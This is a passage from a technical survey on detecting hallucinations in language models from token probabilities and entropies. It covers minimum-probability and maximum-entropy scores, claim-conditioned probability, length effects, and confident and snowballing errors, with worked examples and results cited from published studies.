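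Real tokens are not independent, but however they depend on each other, the false alarm rate for a text of n tokens cannot exceed n times 1%. For a 20-token text that limit is 20%, so the 18% calculated under independence is already close to the worst case. In long texts, dependence can lower the rate considerably. If improbable tokens always came in pairs, as they might when a writer uses an unusual phrase, a 200-token text would contain one pair on average instead of two separate tokens, and the false alarm rate would be 63% instead of 87%.

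Texts also differ in how many improbable tokens they contain. Suppose half of all correct texts are on plain subjects, with 0.2% of their tokens below the threshold, and the other half are on unusual subjects, with 1.8%. At 200 tokens, 33% of the plain texts and 97% of the unusual ones raise a false alarm. The average is 65%, which is lower than the figure that assumes independence, but whether the alarm is raised now depends mostly on the subject. Such a detector could look fairly good on a benchmark where models make more errors on unusual subjects, even if it hadn't located any errors.

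The rate of false alarms also depends on a token's position. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) groups the tokens of reasoning responses into 20 bins by position and finds that the average log-probability rises steadily from first to last. If very low probabilities also become rarer, the second hundred tokens of such a text should add fewer false alarms than the first hundred. Within sentences, however, Yeh and colleagues found that models were least confident about the opening words, where errors were rarest. Only 9% of the first six words were false, compared with 36% of the last six. A paragraph with many sentences has many such openings, any of which can contain the minimum.

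### Scoring by sentence, or adjusting for length

One remedy is to compute the minimum for each sentence separately. With the independent 1% rate, each sentence in a correct text of ten 20-token sentences has an 18% chance of raising an alarm, so 1.8 sentences are flagged on average. The chance of at least one alarm in the text is still 87%, but a reader typically has about two sentences to check instead of a whole page. Someone who needs a single score for the page still has to combine the sentence scores. As described earlier, Manakul and colleagues averaged the sentence maxima, which brings back some dilution, now across sentences.

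*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the minimum token probability to each sentence during generation. Its system, FLARE, drafts a sentence, and if any token's probability falls below a threshold, it searches for documents and rewrites the sentence. With GPT-3.5 on questions that require combining two facts, FLARE got 51.0% of the answers exactly right, compared with 39.4% for a single search at the start and 28.2% without search.

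Most of that gain seems to come from FLARE's use of the drafted sentence as its search query, rather than from the alarm. Searching this way for every sentence, without an alarm, already gave 48.8%. Removing tokens with a probability below 0.4 from the query raised the figure to 51.0%, which suggests that those tokens were often wrong and had been misleading the search. On these questions, accuracy levelled off once about 60% of sentences triggered a search, and on a set of yes-or-no questions it dropped once more than half did. Jiang and colleagues found that searching on 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well. That many alarms would be useless to a person checking facts by hand, but they are tolerable when each one only starts an automatic search.

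Another remedy is to lower the threshold for longer texts. To keep false alarms at 10% with n independent tokens, the share of correct tokens below the threshold has to be

q = 1 − 0.9^(1/n)

This is about 1.05% for 10 tokens, 0.53% for 20 and 0.053% for 200. If low probabilities are spread evenly, so that 1% of correct tokens have a probability below 0.05, 0.5% below 0.025 and so on, the thresholds are 0.052, 0.026 and 0.0026. The year in sentence A, at 0.05, just triggers the alarm in the 10-token version but not in the 20-token one. In a 200-token text, the false year would trigger it only if its probability were below 0.0026. Adjusting for length makes short and long texts comparable, but it also makes a single false detail harder to catch as the text grows, a problem the mean shares.

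The straight-line correction in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin et al.) could in principle set such thresholds from data, but the paper tests it on six scores that don't include the minimum. A straight line may fit the minimum badly because, under the same assumption about low probabilities, the typical maximum surprisal grows with the logarithm of length. It rises by 0.69 each time the text doubles in length, so going from 20 to 40 tokens raises it as much as going from 200 to 400. Fitting the line against the logarithm of length would suit this score better.

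Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, treat detection as a statistical test. Their score compares the whole distribution of a text's token entropies, including its tail, with the distribution expected of sound text, and they derive calibration guarantees that hold when length varies at random. They also prove that the probability of detecting a hallucination approaches one exponentially fast as the text gets longer, the opposite of what happens to the minimum in the table. This result requires hallucination to alter a steady share of the tokens however long the text is, whereas a single invented year may be the only error in a text and alters just half a percent of the tokens if there are 200.

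## Scoring a text by its highest-entropy token

The maximum token entropy of a text is the highest entropy at any step of writing it:

maximum token entropy = max(H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ)

Under the earlier assumptions (twenty equally likely years at the end of sentence A, a single alternative at every other step), sentence A scores 3.00 and sentence B 0.67. Like the minimum token probability, the maximum entropy ranks the false sentence, A, as more uncertain, and extending A to 40 tokens does not lower its score. The maximum also shares the minimum's main weakness, which is that false alarms become more common as texts get longer. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024) lists the maximum as one of four grey-box scores for a sentence, and Manakul and colleagues used it as a baseline for SelfCheckGPT.

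The name "highest-entropy token" is slightly loose because, as *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) points out, entropy belongs to the distribution at a position, not to the token that appears there. The same word can occur twice in a text with very different entropies, and swapping "1931" for "1932" at the end of sentence A would not change the entropy at that step.

### When entropy and surprisal disagree

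Suppose the model gives one year a probability of 0.5 and fifty other years 0.01 each. Greedy decoding picks the most likely year, which has a surprisal of 0.69. That is only slightly above the 0.51 of each word in sentence B, so a detector based on surprisal could easily fail to flag the year. The entropy is 2.65, because it also takes the other fifty years into account.

Now suppose the decoder samples instead. Half the time it writes one of the fifty unlikely years, with a surprisal of 4.6. If the most likely year is correct, surprisal separates the true sentence from the false ones, but entropy can't, since it is 2.65 whichever year the decoder picks. Entropy avoids the randomness of sampling, but it also ignores what the model wrote.

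The limit that greedy decoding places on mean surprisal also holds at each single step: the chosen token's surprisal cannot exceed the entropy. Write p* for the highest probability. No token has a lower surprisal than the most probable one, and the probabilities add up to one, so

H = Σ p(v) × (−ln p(v)) ≥ Σ p(v) × (−ln p*) = −ln p*

At each step, the surprisal of the greedy token is at most the entropy, and the two are equal only when all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely, as in the example of the twenty years. The maximum surprisal of a greedy text is therefore at most its maximum token entropy. A sampled text exceeds this bound whenever it includes a sufficiently unlikely token.

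### Long tails

The inequality gives no limit on how far entropy can rise above surprisal. For a given p*, the entropy is highest when the remaining probability is spread evenly. With m other tokens it is then

H = −p* ln p* − (1 − p*) ln((1 − p*) / m)

If the top token has probability p* = 0.9 and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally, the entropy is 1.02, although the top token's surprisal is only 0.11. With a single alternative the entropy would be 0.33, and with 100,000 it would be 1.48. Greedy decoding picks the same token, with the same probability, in all three cases.

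A step where two years are equally likely has a lower entropy, 0.69, so maximum token entropy scores a 90% favourite with a long tail as more uncertain than an even split between two years. Minimum token probability ranks the two correctly, giving 0.9 for the favourite and 0.5 for the even split.

Long tails are probably common where many wordings would fit, such as at the start of a sentence. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) warn that their entropy-based detector can flag hesitation over style or phrasing, which they saw more at the beginning of an answer. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes high-entropy steps in long reasoning as forks between several viable continuations, so such a step need not lead to an error.

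Computing the entropy at a lower temperature can shrink the tail. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and a value of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results. In the long-tail example, this gives the top token a probability above 0.9999 and brings the entropy near zero, while the entropy of the coin flip stays at 0.69 and that of the tie among twenty years at 3.00. But it also cuts the entropy of the earlier example, with one year at 0.5 and fifty at 0.01, from 2.65 to 0.17. I don't expect one temperature to suit both cases.

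Moslonka and colleagues note that vLLM and OpenAI's interface typically return probabilities at a temperature of 1, even when the decoder used a different temperature, so a detector has to rescale them to the decoder's temperature.

### Estimating entropy from the top few probabilities

Detectors limited to the K most probable tokens at each step estimate the entropy in three ways. Moslonka and colleagues sum −p log₂ p over the K tokens and leave out the rest. Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, adds a term that treats all the missing probability as a single token. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, rescale the K probabilities to add up to one, as *The First Token Knows* does.

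None of these estimates can exceed the true entropy if the K tokens are the most probable ones. The partial sum omits terms that are never negative. Kaltchenko proves the bound for the single tail term, which holds because merging outcomes discards the uncertainty about which of them occurred. Rescaling moves the tail's probability onto the most likely tokens, which can only make the distribution more concentrated.

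However, the size of the bias varies widely. The table gives the estimates for K = 5, counting each year or date as one token.

| Step | True entropy | Partial sum | With a tail term | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One token at 0.9, 1,000 sharing 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| Two equally likely years | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Twenty equally likely years | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.61 |
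| 365 equally likely dates | 5.90 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.61 |

The bias helps in the first row because all three estimates are lower for the long tail than for the coin flip, which is the order a user of greedy decoding would want.

The last row is more worrying because a model that guesses a birthday with no information gets a partial sum of 0.08, lower than for the 90% favourite. The five visible dates have a combined probability of only 0.014, so they contribute almost nothing. Adding a single tail term hardly helps, because nearly all the probability is in that term. Raising K to 20 brings the partial sum to 0.32 and the estimate with the tail term to 0.38, both still below the coin flip. Rescaling avoids this failure, but it cannot distinguish twenty candidates from 365 when K is 5.

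Moslonka and colleagues derive a limit on what the partial sum leaves out. If the missing probability is Q and m further tokens could share it, the missing entropy is at most

Q × ln(m / Q)

They examined 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found that the median Q was below 0.0001 at K = 10. Their decoder sampled from the top 50 tokens, so m = 40 and the missing entropy at a typical step is at most about 0.001. Shapiro and colleagues measured the share of probability in the top K tokens for twelve models. The share ranged from 88% to 98% for five tokens and from 95% to 99.7% for twenty. They conclude that entropy computed from twenty tokens closely approximates the full value.

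That conclusion is safer for an average than for a maximum. If 5% of the probability is missing and 100,000 tokens could share it, the missing entropy can be as high as 0.73, more than the entropy of a coin flip. The maximum also depends on the most uncertain step rather than the typical one, and truncation is likely to distort the entropy most at that step. A detector can at least check the missing probability, Q, there. Kaltchenko's program requests more alternatives in its next call when Q exceeds 0.1.

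### Results with entropy at single tokens

Obeso and colleagues provide a direct comparison of the highest entropy with the highest surprisal. In their first three datasets, the maximum runs over the tokens of one entity. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it runs over the whole answer. These are the AUROCs for answers from two Llama models:

| Data | 8B, surprisal | 8B, entropy | 70B, surprisal | 70B, entropy |
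| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact, long answers | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.812 | 0.842 |
| MATH, whole answers | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.689 |

Entropy did better in six of the eight comparisons, but most differences on long answers are small. Its advantage is clearest on trivia, where, for the 8B model, it beat the simpler of the two trained probes, 0.938 to 0.918. This fits the idea that rival answers matter most when the answer is a single name.

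The MATH results are the only ones here for a maximum over a complete text, and the better score differed between the two models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct solutions, entropy flagged 45% of the 8B model's wrong answers and surprisal flagged 16%. For the 70B model, entropy flagged 32% and surprisal 43%. These results make it hard to recommend either score for whole solutions.

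Another possibility is to use the maximum alongside the mean. The Calibrated Entropy Score of Villani and colleagues first converts both numbers to percentiles. F₀(x) is the share of tokens in a reference set of answers whose entropy is at most x, and the score is

√(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy))

They tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, using 500 answers for each of the 80 model-dataset pairs. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct. The combined score had a median AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.652 for mean token entropy alone. On the same model and dataset, its AUROC was typically 0.007 higher, a small but statistically significant gain. They also tried 44 combinations of the mean, median, maximum and quartiles, and this one had the best average rank.

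So the maximum added very little to the mean, at least on these short answers, whose median length ranged from 4 to 15 tokens across datasets. In this form, it might add even less on longer texts. If the n tokens of a correct text are independent draws from the reference distribution, the expected percentile of their maximum is n/(n + 1), which is 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.995 for 200. A false text of 200 tokens can therefore score only slightly higher than a correct one typically does.

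The study's figures for perplexity match those for mean token entropy to three decimals in all 80 combinations, which would be very unlikely if perplexity had been computed from the probabilities of the written tokens. It was probably computed from the entropies, in which case the study does not compare entropy with surprisal.

Moslonka and colleagues combine averages and maxima in a trained detector. At each step, they compute −p log p for each of the 15 most probable tokens. They then take the average and maximum of each rank's values over the answer and feed them to a logistic regression. The ranks can reach their maxima at different steps, so using these maxima is not the same as using maximum token entropy. Keeping the ranks separate may avoid the problem with partial sums, since an even split between two tokens contributes nothing from the third rank onward, while an even split among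 twenty contributes equally at all 15 ranks.

The detector was trained on TriviaQA answers from four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. On other TriviaQA questions, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.86, against 0.75 to 0.81 for the plain average of the partial sums. It also beat the average for every model on a second set of questions and on a test of whether an answer about a financial report had been written without the relevant page. For one model, performance levelled off when K reached about 8 to 10 tokens. The detector differs from the average both in its learned weights and in its use of maxima, so the improvement can't be attributed to the maxima alone.

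Shapiro and colleagues tested more directly whether the alternatives to the written token contain useful information. Their detector, a small recurrent network, processes the log-probabilities in order, along with features such as the rescaled entropy. It reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over correct and hallucinated answers) of 0.593 with only the written token's log-probability. This rose to 0.635 with five log-probabilities per step and 0.658 with ten, but only to 0.670 with twenty.

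A plain average of the rescaled entropies scored only 0.329 on the same data, about the same as giving every answer the same label. They did not test the maximum. The answers came from existing datasets and other models had often written them, but Llama 3.1 8B supplied the probabilities. Yeh and colleagues had the same problem when they used Llama to score ChatGPT's text.

Kaltchenko tested whether token entropy could help locate errors in GPT-4o's transcriptions of mathematical pages. The test used 12 pages at three resolutions, and three annotators marked the errors. In a pilot that ranked individual tokens by entropy, many isolated tokens scored high and a single error could produce several separate flags, so the main test averaged entropy over ten tokens at a time. Most of the errors fell in the highest-scoring stretches, but some of those stretches, often punctuation next to a formula,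 contained no error. Kaltchenko did not measure precision or recall, so the test shows only that entropy can direct a proofreader to some of the errors.

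## Why correct tokens can be improbable and false ones probable

Every score described so far relies on false tokens being less probable than correct ones. They often are, but many correct tokens are also improbable, which causes false alarms, and some false tokens are very probable, which causes missed errors.

### Harmless reasons for a low probability

The model may have many ways to word the same fact. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" can mean the same thing but have to share the available probability. If nine equally good words split a probability of 0.9 evenly, each gets 0.1, a surprisal of 2.3. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures a word's loss as the probability of its group of synonyms minus its own, which is 0.8 here. Both papers deal with multiple-choice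 questions, where this loss can make a wrong option score higher than the right one, but it also makes true text look suspect in a hallucination detector.

The model may also have several true things to say next. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biography that could continue with the year someone graduated or with the subject they studied. The low probability of either continuation's opening words has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

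If a bridge's designer appears in only a few training documents, a model may give the correct name a probability of 0.03 and divide the rest among better-known engineers. The low probability does reflect weak knowledge here, but the name is still correct. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that many correct answers had low certainty even on questions that the models reliably got right.

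A single improbable but correct token distorts a minimum or maximum more than a mean. Suppose a true text has 40 tokens, 39 with a probability of 0.95 and one, a rare name, with a probability of 0.03. Its minimum of 0.03 makes it look worse than sentence A, which is false and has a minimum of 0.05. Its mean surprisal, however, is 0.14, well below A's 0.35. Averaging dilutes the effect of the rare name, but it would dilute the effect of an invented year in the same way. The mean is less reliable when the whole text could be worded in many ways, as in sentence B.

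Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it can't distinguish nine synonyms from nine rival years with the same probabilities. To tell them apart, a detector has to compare what the alternatives mean.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to remove uncertainty about wording and about what to say next, and to keep only the uncertainty that would change the claim.

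A separate language model, GPT-4 in the experiments, first splits the text into short claims and matches each claim to the words it came from. For each of those words, CCP collects the ten most probable words at that position, including the one the model wrote. Since models write parts of words, CCP gets whole words by using beam search, which extends several continuations in parallel.

CCP then puts each alternative in place of the written word, keeping only the earlier words of the same claim as context. A natural language inference model, a classifier trained to compare two texts, decides how the new version relates to the original. If it entails the original, CCP treats the two words as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative is a rival answer to the same question. If it does neither, CCP assumes that the alternative would have started a different kind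 of claim and ignores it. With E as the total probability of the words that entail the original (including the written word itself) and C as the total for those that contradict it,

CCP = E / (E + C)

Suppose a model has sampled "physician" as the last word of "Her father was a physician", and these were the candidates:

| Candidate | Probability | Compared with "physician" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| physician | 0.3 | the written word |
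| doctor | 0.4 | same meaning |
| lawyer | 0.1 | contradiction |
| widower | 0.2 | unrelated |

CCP = (0.3 + 0.4) / (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875

Counting the synonym raises the word's score from 0.3 to 0.7, and leaving out "widower" raises it to 0.875. The corresponding surprisal falls from 1.20 to 0.13. If "doctor" and "lawyer" swapped probabilities, the written word would still have a probability of 0.3, but its CCP would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5.

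Function words such as "the" and "of" automatically get a CCP of 1. The uncertainty of a claim is one minus the product of the CCPs of its words.

Suppose that only the year in sentence A has alternatives that contradict it, and that twenty years are equally likely. CCP uses ten of them, so the year's score is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10 and the claim's uncertainty is 0.90. If all the alternatives in sentence B are other wordings, its uncertainty is zero. CCP therefore ranks the two sentences correctly.

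With all twenty years included, the year's CCP would have been 0.05. Under greedy decoding with K candidates, a word's CCP cannot fall below 1/K, because no other candidate is more probable than the word itself. That limit is 0.10 for ten candidates and 0.20 for the five that OpenAI's interface returned. Fadeeva and colleagues found that using five candidates instead of ten lowered AUROC by 0.02, and that performance levelled off at eight.

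CCP helps little with rare but correct names. The names of other engineers who might have designed the bridge all contradict the correct one, so CCP keeps them in its calculation and the correct name still looks doubtful.

### Results for CCP

Fadeeva and colleagues had several models write biographies of 100 well-known people. For the English texts, they labelled the claims with FActScore, which automatically checks them against Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC of CCP and of three simpler scores computed over the words of each claim.

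| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Product of probabilities | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

CCP is the best of these for every model, but it is far from a reliable detector. Label errors probably lower all the figures, since FActScore's labels matched those of human annotators on only 77% of claims. On the 100 Vicuna claims that people labelled, CCP scored 0.78, maximum token entropy 0.69 and perplexity 0.65. FActScore scored 0.72 on those claims, even though it uses Wikipedia. But only about 30 of the claims were unsupported, so CCP's lead over FActScore could easily be due to chance.

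CCP also did better than the same three scores on hand-labelled claims in other languages. On Chinese text from Yi 6B, its AUROC was 0.64, and the best of the three reached 0.57. On Russian text from Vikhr 7B, the corresponding figures were 0.68 and 0.63. On Arabic text from GPT-4, which contained few errors, CCP reached 0.56 and the product of probabilities 0.55.

In a biography of Madonna, CCP flagged a wrong number of Grammy awards, while the product of probabilities flagged a true claim. But CCP also gave its maximum uncertainty of 1.0 to a statement the annotators judged correct, that Heisenberg was appointed director of the Max Planck Institute.

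The choice of word scores mattered more than the method of combining them. On Vicuna text, AUROC was 0.66 when Fadeeva and colleagues multiplied the CCPs, 0.65 for either the arithmetic or the geometric mean, and 0.64 for the minimum. These differences are well within the margin of error. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.22 for the product and only 0.13 for the minimum, but that comparison is difficult to interpret because about 22% of the Vicuna claims were unsupported, so even random scores should have had an area of about 0.22. In preliminary experiments with raw entropies, the maximum within a claim worked noticeably better than the average. Most claims are short, which limits the number of harmless tokens that can cause a false alarm.

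The choice of context for the inference model had a larger effect. AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when the model received the whole sentence up to the word instead of only the words of the claim. With so much shared text, the model tended to label every alternative as entailing the original, so even words with different meanings counted as synonyms.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2026) retested CCP on 9,359 claims from 16 models, written in English, French, German and Spanish. CCP had the best AUROC of all the methods, including the paper's own, KTC. It did less well among the claims it rated most suspect, which matter most if a reader will check only a few. Over the range where a detector catches up to 20% of the errors, CCP's average precision was 0.69, so about three in ten of its flags were false alarms. KTC's average precision over the same range was 0.78.

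KTC replaces the inference model with word counts from Wikipedia. It treats two tokens as contradictory if they often have the same neighbours, as "699" and "499" do in a price, because such tokens can take each other's place. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so uncertainty between them adds little to KTC's score, an entropy that is high only when several probable tokens contradict each other. In a test on 100 pairs, KTC also rated synonyms as much less contradictory than other related words, although synonyms might be expected to share neighbours.

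Much of KTC's performance still comes from the probabilities, and comparing meanings added only a small gain in this test. When Dentan and colleagues removed the information about contradictions, the score became the ordinary entropy of the top candidates' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.452, compared with 0.476 for the full method.

The two studies report different slowdowns from CCP. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an 8% increase in running time for 100 biographies, or 3% with a smaller inference model, excluding claim extraction. Dentan and colleagues found that the CCP configurations competitive with KTC added 46% to generation time on a GPU and up to 369% on a CPU, where KTC added 5.6%.

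CCP's advantage may also be limited to claims. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compares it with other methods on 12 datasets for summarisation, translation and question answering. CCP averaged 0.332, below sequence probability at 0.357 and perplexity at 0.385. It was the best of the three on XSum, a set of very short news summaries, but on the medical questions of MedQuAD it scored only 0.028, compared with 0.004 for sequence probability and 0.397 for perplexity. CCP and sequence probability probably did badly on MedQuAD because they multiply over all the words, which penalises long answers.

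### False text made of probable tokens

Suppose the bridge in sentence A opened in 1929, but most web pages about it say 1931. A model trained on those pages may well assign "1931" a probability of 0.95, the same as each of the other nine words. The minimum probability is then 0.95 and the mean surprisal is 0.05, so the false sentence looks safer than sentence B by either measure. No average or quantile of the token probabilities could reverse this ranking, because every token in the false sentence is more probable than every token in B.

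*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) lists false and outdated training data among the causes of hallucination. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty can often reveal errors due to missing knowledge or random sampling, but that errors due to wrong knowledge usually come with low uncertainty. For the latter, it recommends looking facts up or correcting the model's stored knowledge. Common misconceptions are one example of wrong knowledge. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, because the models imitated human misconceptions.

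Models can also make confident errors about facts they usually get right. To find such errors, Simhi and colleagues asked models trivia questions and kept those that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. They then changed the text around the question, for example by adding an introduction in the voice of a child doing a school project, and collected the wrong answers this produced.

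The study measured certainty in three ways, the simplest being the probability of the answer's first token. It set the certainty threshold at the value that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above this threshold. A higher threshold would miss fewer errors but would also flag more correct answers with low certainty.

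Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, compared with at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

These prompts were somewhat artificial, and one of the two settings contained deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used plainer prompts that annotators rated as neutral. Even an instruction to be truthful could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across models and prompts, 3% to 14% of the answers to known questions were wrong, and 9% to 43% of those errors were made with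 high certainty. For Mistral 7B with the neutral prompts, multiplying the two rates gives confident errors on roughly 1% of the known facts in one set of trivia questions and 4% in the other.

These rates understate how common confident errors are, because both studies left out questions that the models could not answer to begin with. That excludes most misconceptions and any other falsehood a model has learned well. But the first-token measure uses only the first token of the answer, so the minimum over all the answer's tokens might detect some of the errors it missed.

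In *HACK*, probes of the models' activations handled the confident errors nearly as well as other errors, while methods based on certainty did much worse on them. The activations therefore contain information about some confident errors that the output probabilities do not.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that as models increasingly admit when they don't know, most of the errors that remain are confident ones, which uncertainty scores are least able to detect. Asking another model to check the text may not solve the problem. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna judged whether text contained hallucinations, and their wrong verdicts were most common at the highest level of confidence.

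### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Suppose a model has written sentence A with its invented year, 1931, and continues, "It was eight years old when war began in 1939." "Eight" follows from 1931 by simple arithmetic, so it may well get a probability of 0.95. But if the year has a 5% chance of being right, and the age is right only when the year is, the age has at most a 5% chance of being right. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) also distinguishes a token's probability from its chance of being correct, and trains a model on attention patterns to estimate how strongly each step depends on the one before.

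Each of the ten words in the new sentence has a probability of 0.95, so the mean surprisal falls from 0.35 for A alone to 0.20 for the two sentences together. Adding a second false claim has therefore made the text look less suspect. The minimum probability stays at 0.05, so it can still flag the passage, but it can't flag the second sentence on its own, whose minimum is 0.95.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied such errors in ChatGPT and GPT-4 using three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%, and each wrong answer came with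 a false justification. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and then gave 13 as a factor. When asked about their own false claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

The models therefore seem to have generated those claims because they were consistent with the answer just given. Most of the claims were not due to missing knowledge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first cut the error rates to 9% and 4%, but nearly all of GPT-4's remaining errors included a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. The questions were chosen because a model cannot reliably answer them in a single step, so the rates do not apply to ordinary text or to current models.

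Zhang and colleagues had no access to the token probabilities, but even the first error would be hard to detect in yes-or-no questions. If nearly all the probability is on "Yes" and "No", greedy decoding picks a token with a probability of about 0.5 or more. A model split evenly between them therefore produces a surprisal and an entropy of only about 0.69, far below those of the invented year.

Chakrabarti measured probabilities in long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Token entropy rose sharply at the first unsupported claim but lost half of that rise within one token. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In the largest model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Difficult topics would also produce clusters of errors, but the increase remained when Chakrabarti looked only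 at answers with both true and false claims.

Chakrabarti counted 2,858 unsupported claims that started a run of errors and 10,900 that directly followed another unsupported claim. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the follow-on errors than for the first ones. Snel and Oh found the same pattern within single hallucinated spans. A detector that scores each claim separately is therefore likely to miss many of the later errors in a run, while one that scores the whole passage by its least probable token can flag the passage if only the first error is improbable.

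## Scoring only names, numbers and other key concepts

Many improbable tokens, such as sentence openings and choices between synonyms, state no fact of their own. A detector can ignore most of them by scoring only the key concepts, meaning the names, numbers, dates and other phrases that contain the checkable part of a claim. This also stops predictable grammar words from diluting the average.

In sentence A, the nouns and the year are "bridge", "river", "traffic" and "1931". Their mean surprisal is 0.79, compared with 0.35 for the whole sentence. The nouns in sentence B have a mean of 0.51, the same as its other words, so A, the false sentence, now ranks as more suspect. But dilution returns if the 30 tokens that extend A include ten more nouns, each with probability 0.95. The mean over A's nouns and year then drops to 0.26, and A looks safer than B again.

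### Checking concepts while the model writes

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, used key concepts to check and repair a text one sentence at a time. They asked GPT-3.5 (the version called text-davinci-003) to write articles, and their system worked as follows for the baseball player Rick Mahler:

1. The model writes a sentence. It describes Mahler as a Major League Baseball pitcher born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida.
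2. The same model lists the key concepts: "pitcher", "Major League Baseball", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".
3. The system scores each concept from its token probabilities and selects the doubtful ones.
4. Starting with the most doubtful, the model writes a yes-or-no question about each concept, such as whether Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida.
5. The system runs a web search for the question, and the model answers it from the results.
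6. At the first "no", the system stops checking and the model rewrites the sentence to agree with the search results. Mahler's birthplace becomes Austin, Texas.
7. The sentence, repaired if necessary, joins the prompt, and the model writes the next one.

The sentences contained 3.3 key concepts on average. Checking all of them would take about seven or eight extra calls to the model and three searches per sentence, so the token scores can save a lot of work. When a model's interface doesn't return probabilities, Varshney and colleagues suggest checking every concept, or as many as time and money allow. *Consistency Is the Key*, by Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, also concentrates on key facts when access to a model is restricted, but looks for inconsistencies in them.

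### One name, three scores

Suppose a model invents a three-token name and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.08, 0.97 and 0.99. The first probability is low because it reflects the model's uncertainty about which name to write. The table compares this name with a longer version of it and with a true three-word description that the model could have phrased differently.

| Phrase | Token probabilities | Minimum | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
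| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented name | 0.08, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| The same name with one more token | 0.08, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| True description | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The invented name looks safer than the true description under both means, and a fourth token makes the name look even safer. The name looks more suspect than the description only under the minimum.

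Varshney and colleagues tested these three formulas on concepts they had labelled true or false. The minimum had the largest area under the precision-recall curve. They plotted the curves without giving the areas, so the size of its advantage is unclear. On average, the probability scores of false concepts were about 0.15 lower than those of true ones.

The minimum is safer for a concept than for a whole text because a concept has fewer tokens. If 1% of correct tokens have a probability below 0.05, as assumed earlier, a correct three-token phrase raises a false alarm only 3% of the time. The real rate for names is probably higher, since rare but correct names often start with an improbable token.

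They also compared two ways of scoring a whole sentence by its least probable token. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.568 with the minimum over all tokens and 0.623 with the minimum over only the tokens in key concepts. Random scores would have an area of about 0.47, because about 47% of the sentences were false. Ignoring the other tokens increased the margin over random scores by more than half, but the sentence score was still weak.

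### Detection and repair

For the main test, Varshney and colleagues manually checked the first five sentences on each of 150 topics. When the model answered its questions from search results, the system flagged 86% of the false sentences, but also 48% of the correct ones. It flagged 88% of the false concepts, and 58% of the concepts it flagged were false. When the model answered from memory, the system flagged only 64% of the false sentences and 46% of the false concepts.

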